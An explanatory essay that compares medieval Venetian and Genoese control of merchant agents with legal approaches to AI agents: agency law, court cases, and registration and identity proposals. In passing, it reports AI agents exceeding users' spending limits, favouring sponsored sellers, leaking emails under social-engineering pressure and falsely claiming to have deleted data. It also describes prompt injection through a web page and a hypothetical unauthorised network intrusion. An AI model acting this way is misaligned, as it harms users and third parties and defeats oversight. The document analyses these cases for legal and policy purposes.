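All these penalties depended on the agent being in Venice or one of its colonies. If he fled elsewhere with the money, tracking him down cost too much, and a foreign ruler had little reason to hand him over. Seizing what he left behind was seldom enough. Many agents probably had little property, since over 40 per cent had non-noble names and one was a former slave. The rich kept most of their wealth in goods they could take with them. Trading contracts did not require guarantors, and the law made only sons still under their father's authority liable for his debts.

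González de Lara argues that agents came home because they earned more as Venetians than they could as residents of another city. Here the state created that difference, which is the rent R in the condition for honesty. From 1082 Venetians usually paid no tariffs in the Byzantine Empire, where local merchants paid 10 per cent. Even after the Pisans won a reduction in 1111, they paid 4 per cent on most of their imports. Venice also forced all traders in the northern Adriatic to bring their goods to the city and sell them wholesale there, so its merchants profited as middlemen. The state rented them space on its galleys and protected them at sea for less than their rivals paid.

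Suppose an agent holds 300 pounds of investors' money and can earn 40 pounds a year more as a Venetian than he could elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, his place in Venetian trade is worth 0.9 × 40/0.1 = 360 pounds to him, so he returns. If the yearly advantage falls to 30 pounds, it is worth only 270 and he does better to flee. The calculation assumes that he expects to trade forever, but even an older agent had something to lose, because retired merchants could still invest in other people's voyages and hold public office.

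The same rent made judgments easier to collect. In the first case, the agent would rather pay any sum below 360 pounds than leave Venice for good. The law also forbade a defendant to leave the city or dispose of his goods before the dispute was over.

For this to work, Venice had to keep the profits of its trade for its own citizens. It barred foreigners from shipping goods from the city or trading in its colonies, and in the 1270s it also barred them from employing Venetians as agents. Without this last ban, a fugitive could have invested the stolen money in Venetian trade through an honest Venetian and lost very little. Immigrants had to pay taxes for ten years to become citizens, or twenty-five years from 1305. Genoa at that time required three years of residence.

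An alternative explanation is that rich merchants wanted to keep out competitors. González de Lara replies that Genoa's elite would then have introduced similar rules, and that Venice would have restricted its own citizens' imports permanently instead of only when a glut was lowering profits. This is suggestive, but Genoa suffered from civil wars, and its leading families may have been unable to agree on such rules. Her theory doesn't depend on why Venice adopted the rules, because reserving profits for Venetians gave agents a reason to return either way.

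The state could also exclude a cheat who did come home. Some contracts mention a state licence to trade from 1200, and over half of the 261 contracts from 1200 to 1261 require the agent to have one. A law of 1331 banned insolvent merchants from the Rialto, the city's marketplace. Its preamble and the way officials applied it show that it was aimed at fraudsters, not people who had been unlucky.

There is less evidence that Venice excluded cheats before then. González de Lara cites a contract of 1242 in which Omobone Barbo protected himself in case he was not chosen for a convoy. She suggests he may have had a judgment pending against him, but the contract gives no reason why he might have been left out. There is better evidence of the threat that kept agents from fleeing, since a fugitive lost access to Venetian trade without anyone having to refuse him a licence.

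### How Genoa managed with less information

Genoa also used courts to control distant agents, but its courts could not verify an agent's profits. The best-known evidence comes from the register of a notary called John the Scribe, which contains 612 trading contracts from 1155 to 1164, involving 479 people.

Greif argues in *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories* that investors in Genoa, unlike the Maghribi traders, did not share news about agents or punish those who had cheated other investors. An agent who cheated one investor could therefore expect work from another. If he stole an investor's capital, he could also use it to become an investor himself and hire agents on the same terms as his victim. To make honesty more attractive than stealing, an investor would have had to pay his agent all the profit and part of the capital, so nobody would have invested.

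The courts dealt with this problem by punishing theft that an investor could prove. If the notary's register showed that an agent had received 100 pounds and he returned nothing, no one had to investigate prices in Constantinople. Genoese law also held an agent's whole family liable, so he could not escape the debt by leaving. The threat worked even on an agent near the end of his career, because his relatives would still be in Genoa when he was old or dead.

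Limiting theft in this way let investors rely on private reputation at a wage they could afford. In the numerical example used for the Maghribi traders, an agent who could steal 10 needed a wage of at least 5.95 to stay honest when half the merchants would still hire a cheat, but he was worth only 5 to his employer. If a court makes outright theft unprofitable, so that the agent can get away only with misreporting worth 4, and his outside income is still 1, the lowest wage that keeps him honest falls to 4 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.65. The investor can then afford to hire him.

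An agent's reputation with his own patron had to deter the smaller frauds that courts couldn't detect. One agent, Ansaldo Baialardo, sailed for the nobleman Ingo da Volta between 1156 and 1158. He built up 142 lire, more than three and a half times the price of a house, by reinvesting only what he had earned. An agent in his position had good reason not to risk losing his patron by cheating.

Genoese law strengthened the tie between an agent and the first investor to hire him. That investor could decide how much money the agent carried for others, and he took a share of the profit on it. In Venice an agent could combine funds from different investors without anyone's permission. Rodolfo Suligo, for example, raised money from at least fifteen investors for a single voyage in 1234.

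González de Lara points to other signs that Genoese courts could not verify profits. Loans and sea loans in Genoa carried a double penalty for late payment, as in Venice, but Genoese commenda contracts did not. A Genoese agent also had to return in person and hand over all the proceeds, which the investor then divided with the agent's help. A Venetian agent could send the investor's share home with someone else and keep his own share.

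Many agents in John the Scribe's register also invested their own money. Greif notes that 80 per cent of the investment made through agents, by value, went through partnerships in which the agent supplied a third of the capital. Medieval Sourcebook's *Partnership Agreements* includes a contract of this kind, from Marseilles in 1248, that gave the agent half the profit. On those terms, an agent who hides 60 pounds of profit gains 30, compared with 45 under the Venetian commenda. A weaker court or a smaller rent would then be enough to keep him honest.

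John's clients may not have been typical of the city. Thirty-seven noble families supplied 90 per cent of the capital in his register, but later contracts show humbler investors. Macmillan's *Contract for a Trading Venture* translates one from 1198 that lists some investors in a voyage to Corsica and Sardinia only by their occupation. John's 612 contracts are also a small part of the evidence. Van Doosselaere's *Commercial Agreements and Social Dynamics in Medieval Genoa* (2009) draws on 20,000 notarial records from 1150 to 1435.

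### Could family or private reputation explain Venice?

González de Lara's evidence for Venice comes from 969 notarial acts written between 1021 and 1261, which contain 435 trading contracts and name 547 people. Notaries around the Mediterranean and the Black Sea drew them up, so they do not reflect the habits of a single office. But they over-represent people who wanted a legally binding document. Venetian courts also enforced spoken agreements, which the collection does not include.

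This bias matters most for her argument that family loyalty was not what kept agents honest. Only about 9 per cent of the contracts were between relatives, but relatives who trusted each other may not have bothered with a notary. She replies that some clearly did, including a widow who lent money to her granddaughter and a nun who invested in her son's voyage. The share of family contracts also fell from 37.5 per cent in the eleventh century to 7 per cent in the twelfth, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because she could classify only twelve contracts from before 1121. Still, loyalty to relatives can't explain the several hundred investments in the collection that were made outside the family.

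She also gives religion and personal honesty a small role. When a merchant died abroad, the standard document that entrusted his goods to others threatened them with hell in the company of Judas and added a fine of five pounds of gold. Experienced agents also got the same terms as beginners. If investors had relied on an agent's character, a man with a long honest record should have got a better deal.

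She argues that Venetian agents dealt with too many investors for bilateral reputation to work. Those who appear at least twice in the documents raised money from 4.57 investors on average, while Genoese agents typically relied on one. Some of this difference may come from the sample. More than three quarters of the Venetian traders appear only once, and if most of their contracts have disappeared, the surviving ones could hide working relationships that lasted years. Lost contracts are a less likely explanation for the better-documented careers. Romano Mairano raised money from 43 people in 35 families. Gradenigo, the man who lost goods on *Lo Carello*, had 14 investors from outside his family, and only two of them financed him more than once.

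She argues against multilateral reputation on the grounds that Venetian investors were often not traders and had no obvious way to follow an agent's conduct. Only a quarter of the investors who appear more than once also worked as agents, whereas most Maghribi traders both invested and worked as agents. She also finds no business letters between agents and their investors, but this is weak evidence because a collection of notarial acts would not contain letters. The contrast with the Maghribi traders also depends on Greif's account of them, which Edwards and Ogilvie dispute.

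González de Lara's most direct evidence that public controls mattered is the change in contracts. Venetians mostly used sea loans in the twelfth century but switched to the commenda between about the 1180s and the 1220s, just as the governors, convoys and other controls appeared. One would expect this if investors accepted a share of the profit only once a court could check it. But almost 95 per cent of the contracts in the Genoese register of John the Scribe were already some form of commenda, decades before Venice had its controls. González de Lara suggests that Genoese investors could use them because they monitored their agents informally. The commenda therefore needed some way to check profits, but not necessarily a public one, so the timing in Venice supports her theory but doesn't prove it.

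Private reputation may have helped in Venice more than she allows. But it doesn't easily explain why someone like Soria could entrust 8 pounds to a man outside her family. Soria could hardly have threatened him with the loss of her future business, and nothing suggests that she belonged to a network of traders who would punish him on her behalf.

A public system could protect small investors like her. Licences and registered contracts recorded who had sailed with whose money. Scribes, governors and fellow travellers supplied evidence of what the agent had done with it, and the courts could take his goods or his house. But the system could do little about an agent who stayed away. Venetian law worked because membership of the city was worth more to most agents than the money they could steal, and it would have worked less well if their trade had been opened to everyone or had become less profitable.

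This arrangement put outsiders at a disadvantage. Venetian custom did not let a foreigner testify against a Venetian, and 96.5 per cent of the contracts in González de Lara's collection are between Venetians. The Genoese had poorer information but fewer such barriers. In John the Scribe's register, non-Genoese received or carried at least 18 per cent of the money that investors sent abroad through agents.

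## When does the law treat an AI agent's act as its principal's?

A third party who sells to an agent wants to know whether the agent's promise to pay binds the principal. That depends on attribution, which means legally treating one actor's conduct as another's. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) presents agency as the simplest form of attribution.

Suppose a café owner tells her AI agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most $500, and it orders one for $900 from a seller who doesn't know about the limit. The seller wants his money, but the owner doesn't want to pay. Judges developed agency law for disputes between people, so it helps to consider first what would happen if a human assistant had placed the order.

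### If a human assistant had placed the order

Most US agency law comes from court decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the main rules. The Restatement is not binding by itself, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative. Under its definition, an agency relationship begins when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees, even without a contract.

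An agent has actual authority to take an action if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to take it. The assistant had actual authority to spend $450 but not $900, because nobody could reasonably understand "at most $500" to allow the larger amount.

Most instructions are less exact than the café owner's. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning, and whose employer takes a phone call before he can ask how to send it. He pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. They think he probably had implied authority to choose FedEx, since the matter was urgent and nobody had set a budget. If the café owner had asked only for a good grinder by tomorrow, she might have had to pay the $900.

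Even with a clear limit, the owner may have to pay if the assistant had apparent authority. This requires that the seller reasonably believed the assistant could place the order for her, and that he can trace that belief to something she said or did. For example, she may have told him that her assistant handles all the café's purchases, or paid for two similar orders without complaint. The contract then binds her at $900 despite the private limit. But a seller who has only the assistant's word cannot hold her to the contract on this ground, even if he knew of no limit.

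Apparent authority can continue after the job ends. If the owner dismisses the assistant on Monday and he orders the grinder on Tuesday, the contract may still bind her, because the seller has no reason to think anything has changed. If she learns that the assistant is placing large orders in her name and does not warn the seller, she may also be liable for the seller's loss once he has shipped the grinder.

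A seller who thinks the assistant is buying for himself gets extra protection. The owner cannot rely on a secret limit on the assistant's authority if a seller who knew about her would reasonably have assumed that his authority was wider. Desai and Riedl explain that the assistant is also a party to such a contract, because the seller could assess only his ability to pay.

Finally, the owner can accept an unauthorised order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She ratifies the purchase if she learns the price and then either agrees to pay it or uses the grinder in her café. The contract then has the same effect as if she had authorised it from the start. She cannot ratify only part of the contract by keeping the grinder and paying only $500.

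### Who bears the loss

The assistant had a duty to stay within his actual authority and obey the owner's lawful instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and has to cover the extra $50 himself. By the same reasoning, if the contract binds the café owner, she must pay the seller $900 but can claim $400 from the assistant.

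If the contract does not bind her, the seller can sue the assistant instead, because a person who claims to act for a principal implicitly promises that he has the power to do so. If the seller spends $60 to fetch the grinder back and can resell it for only $700, the assistant would owe him $260. Either way, the person who ignored the limit bears the loss, provided he has the money.

An assistant who keeps to the limit can still breach his other duties. He must act with the care that agents normally show in similar circumstances, so he may be liable if he spends $480 on a grinder that runs on the wrong voltage. He must also be loyal to the owner, and he breaches that duty if he takes a $30 commission from the seller, unless he first told her all the material facts and she agreed. A disloyal agent can lose pay he has already earned, and a court may also award punitive damages.

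A separate rule makes employers liable for torts that their employees commit within the scope of employment. Torts are wrongs such as fraud or careless injury, so this rule would not decide whether the owner agreed to pay $900. It would matter if the assistant hit the seller's van while driving over to collect the grinder. The owner would not be liable if the assistant hit the van on an independent trip that he did not intend to serve any of her purposes.

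### Why software fits badly

In an official comment, the drafters of the Restatement wrote that a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that both must be persons, meaning individuals, organisations, governments or other entities that can hold rights and owe duties. The drafters classed programs "at present" as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Powell considers this classification outdated because the drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, while newer systems respond to events nobody anticipated. Powell would therefore recognise these newer systems as legal persons.

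Whether the AI agent counts as a legal agent or an instrument can decide who pays for the grinder. If it is a legal agent, the owner could argue that she gave it no authority to spend more than $500 and told the seller nothing. If it is an instrument, the order is her own act, much as if she had typed in the wrong amount. Contract law does not usually release people from a contract for a mistake like that unless the other side knew or should have known about it. If $900 is a normal price for a grinder, the seller may have had no reason to suspect one.

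The two approaches will often give the same result. An AI agent that shops through its owner's account, with her name and card, gives the seller good reason to think that she accepts responsibility for the order. The difference is greatest when the AI agent tells a new seller that it is acting for somebody.

Desai and Riedl add that agency requires consent, which software cannot give. This matters little in a dispute between the owner and the seller, since a court can determine what the owner authorised without asking whether the AI agent agreed to it. The lack of consent is a bigger obstacle to imposing the duties of loyalty, care and obedience on the AI agent, because an agent takes on those duties by agreeing to act.

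Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court can ask a human assistant why he thought $900 was acceptable, but Kolt points out that researchers still can't reliably establish what an AI agent knows or whether it reports what it knows accurately. A court could avoid this problem by asking how a reasonable person would have understood the instruction. Kolt cites a similar proposal by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who would judge AI agents by objective standards because such agents have no intentions.

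The remedies are harder to fix. A human assistant would owe $400 to the owner or $260 to the seller. An AI agent owns nothing, so the loss stays with whichever of the two bears it first, unless the deployer or developer has to compensate that person. Desai and Riedl expect AI agents to come with terms of service that disclaim perfect operation, as other software does, so the owner's contract with the deployer may not help her. If it doesn't, she would have to rely on negligence or product liability law.

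Agency law also requires an identifiable principal, which an AI agent may lack. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the two-party structure the law depends on breaks down when several companies and the user all shape the software's behaviour.

The American Law Institute's rules already cover arrangements with several parties. Two or more principals can appoint the same agent. An agent who acts for several principals in a deal between them must tell each about the others, and an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The difficulty is that these rules depend on somebody knowing who appointed whom and being able to make the necessary disclosures. The café owner cannot know whether the deployer has instructed her AI agent to favour certain sellers. If her AI agent passes the purchase to a second AI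 agent, the "agent" responsible for the second one's conduct is also a program.

### Attribution without agency

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every US state has adopted, deals with part of this problem. Under section 14, "electronic agents" can form a contract between the parties who use them even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. An individual can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. Despite the name, the drafters' comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool as generally responsible for the results.

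The café owner therefore cannot escape the contract merely because no human agreed to $900. But section 14 has no rule for a program that exceeds its user's instructions, and it leaves the terms of the contract to other law. The Act lets an individual undo some of her own mistakes in dealing with the other side's electronic agent, if the system gave her no chance to correct them. This is unlikely to help the owner, because her own AI agent made the mistake.

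The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, addresses unexpected actions more directly. It covers computer systems that can act without a person reviewing or intervening in each action. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing such actions. Otherwise, an action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose.

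There is an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller who receives an ordinary order for a $900 grinder has no reason to suspect a problem, so he can hold the user to it. If the AI agent offers him $9,000 for the same grinder, he probably can't hold the user to that offer.

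The three approaches give different results only on some facts:

| What happened | Agency rules, by analogy | The AI agent as a tool | UNCITRAL model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new seller accepts $900, the normal price, and the owner has told him nothing | Owner not bound | Owner bound | Owner bound |
| The seller accepts $900 after the owner has paid for similar orders | Owner bound | Owner bound | Owner bound |
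| The owner has told the seller about the $500 limit | Owner not bound | Owner probably not bound, since the seller should see the mistake | Seller cannot rely on the order if the owner could not reasonably have expected it |
| The AI agent agrees to $9,000 for a $900 grinder | Owner not bound, unless the seller had unusual grounds to think she approved | Owner probably not bound, since the mistake is obvious | Seller probably cannot rely on the order |

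In the first situation, the owner should arguably pay because she chose to use an AI agent and could have picked a different one or approved the purchase herself, while the seller had no way to discover the limit. But an ordinary customer can do little to test an AI agent before using it. The deployer is better able to prevent the error, yet it loses nothing on the order if the owner has to pay. Making the owner pay therefore protects sellers without giving the deployer much more reason to be careful.

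The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. It also leaves some doubt about who "uses" an AI agent that a company operates and a customer instructs. The user is most naturally the customer when the agent shops for her, and the company when the agent answers her complaint.

### What courts have done with automated decisions

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's statements without relying on agency law. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and Air Canada refused.

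Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument because it considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

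The decision has limited reach because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether software can commit a company to a contract, because Moffatt won on the ground that the airline had carelessly given out false information. Desai and Riedl note that simple rule-based chatbots can give wrong answers too, so the outcome did not depend on how autonomous the software was.

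*Mobley v. Workday* raises the question of when a software company is itself an agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination.

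US anti-discrimination statutes apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, a job applicant, to proceed with claims that Workday's screening tools had a discriminatory effect. He alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates. The judge reasoned that treating software decisions differently from human ones could undermine the anti-discrimination laws. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

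On Mobley's argument, the agent is Workday, a company with assets, and it acts through its screening software. The ruling concerns the meaning of "agent" in particular statutes, so it would not settle whether the café owner's AI agent can bind her. Because the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, she did not decide whether the tools discriminated. The ruling does offer a way to hold a supplier liable when the organisation that uses its software is not the only one at fault.

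### Is agency law still worth using?

Cheong and colleagues argue that the analogy between human and AI agents fails because it is unclear who the principal and agent are, because AI agents cannot perform an agent's duties, and because the penalties behind those duties do not work on software. Their most concrete evidence is about duties. They cite experiments in which AI agents negotiating purchases often departed from limits that users had set, as the café owner's agent did. In a study of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after a stranger made the request sound urgent.

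They also argue that a court would have no standard of care to apply. For a human broker, a court can look to the profession's licensing exams, codes of conduct and past malpractice cases to see what a competent broker does. Benchmarks for AI agents rank the models but don't establish how careful an agent should be when it spends someone's money.

These failures show that users need protection, but they don't by themselves show that agency law is the wrong framework. Human agents also overspend and take secret commissions, which is why the law imposes duties on them. A stronger argument against relying on agency law, which Kolt also makes, is that penalties such as fines and disgrace do not deter software.

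Cheong and colleagues' objection to treating AI agents like employees is less convincing. Courts decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment partly by asking if he was pursuing his own purposes. Cheong and colleagues argue that this test doesn't translate to AI agents, which do not get drunk or have personal motives. But if an AI agent never goes off on private business, one could equally conclude that nearly everything it does is within its scope. The difficult case would be a stranger taking control of the agent through instructions hidden in a web page. Cheong and colleagues do accept the idea behind employer liability, that whoever can best manage a risk should be liable for it.

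Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are not agents in law, but they would use agency law as a specification for designing them. Agency law identifies the harms to avoid, and engineers can often prevent these more reliably than a threat of damages could. An AI agent can buy something only if the seller's systems accept its order, usually through an application programming interface (API), which accepts only certain kinds of request. On this approach, the café owner's payment system could refuse any charge above $500, and the seller's API could require the AI agent to identify its principal and the limits of its authority, so the seller would always know of those limits.

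This is a good answer to the grinder problem, but it covers less than it seems to. Kolt describes AI agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which type and click in a web browser as a human would, so a seller may see only an ordinary customer. A spending cap also wouldn't stop an agent from buying the wrong grinder for $480.

Engineers also cannot easily write loyalty into an API. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because its deployer has a deal with that seller. A spending limit of $500 would not prevent this. They want developers to include loyalty to the user in the training that shapes an AI agent's behaviour. A deployer that profits from the deal has little reason to ask for this training, so a legal duty on the deployer would still be useful.

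The two groups also disagree about whether AI agents can keep their principals informed. Desai and Riedl think software can be made to report with little room to disobey. Cheong and colleagues cite an AI agent that told a user it had deleted certain names when they were still in the material it was working from. Both can be right, because a payment system can automatically report a $900 charge to the owner even if the AI agent gives a false explanation for the purchase.

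Kolt puts more weight on agency law as a way to understand the problems, but doubts that its usual remedies will be enough. He considers an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify the platform, the customers or the acceptable ways of marketing to them, and no list of rules could cover everything. Under agency law, an agent should infer what the principal reasonably wants and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to ask for clarification. But he thinks translating the duty of loyalty into software is, on some level, the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue what people really want.

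Desai and Riedl object that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects how agency law protects third parties in contracts. The grinder case supports them, because the seller's rights depend on what he could reasonably believe about the owner. They also criticise Kolt for judging AI agents by penalties designed for humans when developers can restrict software directly. This second criticism is fair, but developers and deployers still need a reason to pay for the restrictions, and liability can provide one.

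In a 2023 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay proposed putting AI agents inside existing legal forms, such as companies, so that claimants have an entity to sue. A court could then attribute the AI agent's acts to the company without deciding whether software can itself be a legal person. The seller of the grinder would gain little from this if the company had no assets. Desai and Riedl warn more generally that giving software legal personality could shield the people behind it from liability.

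Gervais and Nay would also build an understanding of law into AI agents. In a passage that Kolt quotes, they expect this understanding to handle most everyday situations but never highly ambiguous ones that need a human court. Disputes about authority are often ambiguous in this way, because few principals state a limit as clearly as the café owner did.

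## How could AI agents be identified and registered?

The seller of the grinder cannot apply any rule about authority until he knows whose AI agent placed the order, and he may have only a name that the software gave him. Unlike the seller, a Venetian investor knew which merchant had her money, and a scribe on the merchant's ship registered the goods he loaded. If AI agents were registered, the seller could look up the name.

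### What should the list contain?

A register could list several parts of the café owner's AI agent. One is the model, which thousands of other businesses may also use. Another is the deployment, the shopping service that the deployer built by adding instructions and tools to the model. A third is the owner's account with that service. A fourth is the running copy of the software that the service starts when she asks for a grinder. That copy may finish within minutes and may start more copies to help it.

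If the register listed the model, the seller could learn who trained the software but not who used it to buy a grinder. An entry for the running copy would match this particular order, but the copy might no longer exist by the time he packed the parcel. An entry for the account would let him trace the owner, provided the deployer checked her identity when she opened it. An entry for the deployment would let him find the company that could correct a fault affecting all its customers.

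A register of the people and companies responsible for agents would be the shortest and the easiest to keep up to date. But it helps the seller only if the order carries an identifier that links it to the right entry, as a number plate links a car to its owner. Making that link reliable is most of the difficulty.

### Which person, and which AI agent?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man's Claude app offers to speed up his home internet, and he accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a service that runs on a GPT model, and a group of small agents built on Qwen, an openly available model, examines nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission.

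The man asks Claude what happened. The Qwen copies no longer exist. An AI agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude authorised one of the connections, but nobody claims it. The other AI agents all insist that they stayed within their instructions.

Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean a link between an AI agent's act and a human principal. They compare it to the know-your-customer rules for banks, which help investigators trace a payment to a person. Investigators have to find the human before a court can decide whether any human is liable.

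"Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with coherent goals. This is harder than telling people apart, because a person's goals stay with one body, while a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. Counting copies doesn't show how many agents there are, because eighteen copies of Claude might act as one agent with a single goal, or they might have different tasks and memories and work against each other.

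The seller of the grinder needs only thin identity, because he wants $900 from someone who can pay it. Thick identity matters to a customer who checks an AI agent's past record, because an update may have changed the software's behaviour but not its name. Arbel and colleagues want thick identity mainly so that the law can penalise AI agents themselves, since a penalty on the wrong agent would not deter the one that did the harm.

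### A company that AI agents run

Their solution to both problems is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would also have a digital certificate that uniquely identifies it, and the law would recognise its contracts and property transfers only if they included the certificate.

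Suppose the café owner sets up an A-corp to do her purchasing. She gives the certificate to a managing AI agent, which can give other AI agents narrow permissions, such as permission to buy kitchen equipment. The certificate provides thin identity because a seller who receives it with an order can trace the order to the owner. She might then be responsible for harm that she could reasonably have prevented.

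Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AI agents need to pursue their goals. A manager that gave control to an AI agent with different goals might lose those resources, so it would have reason to choose and audit its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals, whatever mix of models and copies they contain.

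The certificate would work well for contracts, because a seller can insist on seeing it before shipping anything. It would help much less in the story about the home network, where the access points required only a default password. An AI agent that enters a network without permission has no reason to present a certificate that can be traced to its owner.

The argument about thick identity is more speculative because it predicts how a market in A-corps would develop, and no such market exists. Even if careless A-corps eventually fail, their failure does little to help the people they have already harmed.

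### Identifiers and legal objects

In an earlier and simpler proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving an identifier to each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Deployers could issue the identifiers, and a person dealing with the system could use one to find out whether it has a safety certificate or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Some of this information would apply only to that copy and some to its whole class, just as aircraft records can cover a single aeroplane or every aeroplane of its type.

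The scheme works only if deployers have a reason to join, for example because their trading partners ask for identifiers. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for AI systems that make payments or contact people. Arbel and colleagues accept that such identifiers could provide thin identity but not thick identity. That limit makes sense, because an identifier for today's session does not show whether tomorrow's session will pursue the same goals.

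A seller who has an AI agent's valid identifier may still not know whether anyone had the right to place the order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the technical standards that AI agents now use to communicate and log in. These standards can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. For example, a café's computer system might let an agent place orders even though nobody who can commit the café to a purchase had agreed to this.

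The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed in November 2026, would enter each AI system in an independent registry as a "legal object" tied to one or more identified people or companies. A cryptographic link would connect the entry to a machine-readable legal document that sets out what the AI system may do. Software would check each act against this document when the act occurs. The document could also include the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment. If the responsible person withdrew the AI system's authority, the system would lose its legal power to act.

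For the grinder, the document would state the $500 limit, so the check would catch the $900 order, which an identifier could not do. But somebody has to write the limit down first, and an instruction to find "a good grinder by tomorrow" gives the software much less to check. Blycha and colleagues list both drafting and participants who stay outside the design as limits. They also list testing it in practice as an open question.

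### The AI AGENT Act

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would make registration a condition of access to large online platforms, though the bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), is mainly about competition. A discussion draft published in June, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), would let people use an AI agent of their choice on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair terms. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the interface.

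Warner's office promises a registry of trusted AI agents in its one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act*. The draft, however, would register providers rather than individual AI agents. A provider is any organisation that operates or offers such AI agents, or any user who runs one for herself. So the café owner would have to register with a federal agency if she downloaded an AI agent and used it on one of these platforms.

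The FTC could let providers register just by attesting that they meet its terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not require the provider's AI agents to stay off the platforms in the meantime, so a dishonest provider might have months of access. It also doesn't specify what an entry must contain or require the FTC to make the register public. It does direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to identify or develop technical standards for verifying an AI agent's identity and registration.

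Registered AI agents would have duties much like those of a human agent. They could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, and they would have to follow her directions and meet her reasonable expectations. They could pass her task to another company's AI agent only with her express permission, and that agent would then have the same duties. Terms of service could not remove these requirements. A statute can thus impose duties that agency law has trouble imposing on software.

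A provider that broke these duties, or whose AI agents did, could lose its registration, and it could also be fined. In setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so a one-dollar overcharge to 100,000 customers could count as 100,000 violations. This addresses the problem of small frauds by many copies of one AI agent.

If a recognised body had certified a provider, the FTC would presume that the provider complied unless there was evidence to the contrary. The draft bars a certification body that is owned or controlled by a single provider or platform, or that gets most of its revenue from one. But a body could still get all its revenue from fees paid by the providers it assesses, as long as no single provider paid more than half, and this would give it some reason to be lenient with all of them.

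The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same scheme of registration, deregistration and certification in Warner's bill. The firm notes that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated AI agent acts without authority. The seller would know whom to ask for his $900, but whether that party owed it would still depend on agency or contract law.

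### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations whose computer systems AI agents use (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). An organisation that followed these standards would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every AI agent on its systems and verify who built and operates each one. It could not rely on a vendor's word alone for this verification, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office).

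Such an inventory would help a hospital that does not know which AI agents its employees and suppliers have installed. But the hospital would keep the list itself, and the standards Sabin describes would not require it to show the list to outsiders. A patient or trading partner might therefore know no more than before. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

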